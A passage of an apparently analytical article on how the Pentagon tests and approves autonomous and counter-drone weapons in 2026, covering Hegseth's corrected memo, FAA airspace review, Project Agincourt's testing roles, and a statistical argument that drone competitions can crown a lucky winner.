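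In a corrected version of the memo dated 5 November, Hegseth also told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Published accounts don't mention a similar requirement for approvals that turn out badly. Officials who doubt the evidence may therefore find it safer to approve, although it is too early to know whether this has happened.

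The corrected version removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular Pentagon lawyer. The deletion may only reflect a change in the organization chart, since the same correction removed every reference to that lawyer's post and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the deletion.

Not all of these weapons are autonomous, and the ones that are will often fall under the exemption for defending bases. But inside the United States, they face a check from outside the military. Under an agreement announced on 9 November, the Federal Aviation Administration will assess the safety risks of counter-drone systems and can restrict the airspace around them, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. The agency has already assessed a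 military laser. Hegseth said such lasers had gone into use on the southern border "rapidly and safely", which suggests that an outside assessment needn't cause much delay.

The aviation regulator's job is to protect people who fly over the United States, but civilians in a foreign war zone have no equivalent body to examine the test results of the weapons used around them.

### Should the people who want the weapon test it?

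By early July 2026, Hegseth had created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). That office now runs Project Agincourt, the effort to build a separate command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review expects the office to handle technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. The people who promote the weapons and those who deploy them would then produce much of the evidence about whether they work.

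*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The project's leaders say that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, but only the Senate's armed services committee had backed it when the National Law Review described it.

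The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, argue that their approach will require better evidence than the old one. They wrote in a letter, quoted by MeriTalk, that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Soldiers who depend on a weapon have a strong reason to reject one that doesn't work. They may also spot a problem in an afternoon that a formal test would take a year to report. In Ukraine, where armies have adapted their drones this way, drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times.

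Users are good judges of whether a drone flies, survives jamming and hits what they wanted to hit. They are worse at judging how often it attacks civilians, because they may never find out what a destroyed lorry was carrying, and they didn't choose the test conditions to answer that question. A competition that rewards destroyed launchers will favour drones with a low threshold for attack, unless the organizers also put lorries on the range and penalize each hit on them.

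Competitions can mislead even when the organizers do this. Suppose 20 companies enter drones that all choose a wrong target in 5% of their attacks, and each drone makes 40 attacks. There is a 94% chance that at least one drone will finish without a mistake. It will look like the winner, although it is no better than the others. If independent testers then ran 59 new trials with that drone, they would have a 95% chance of seeing it attack a wrong target at least once. This wouldn't take long, and the companies could keep competing in the meantime.

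The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". An autonomous weapon that needs the senior review must therefore get approval, or a waiver, before it can be used in combat. Its combat record can later help officials decide whether to buy it in large numbers, but under the current directive that record can't be the evidence for first fielding it.

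Operational tests will also have to cover the supervisors, because the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine relies on people to monitor actions that AI starts. MeriTalk notes that West and Strasiser don't specify in their letter when operational testing will begin.
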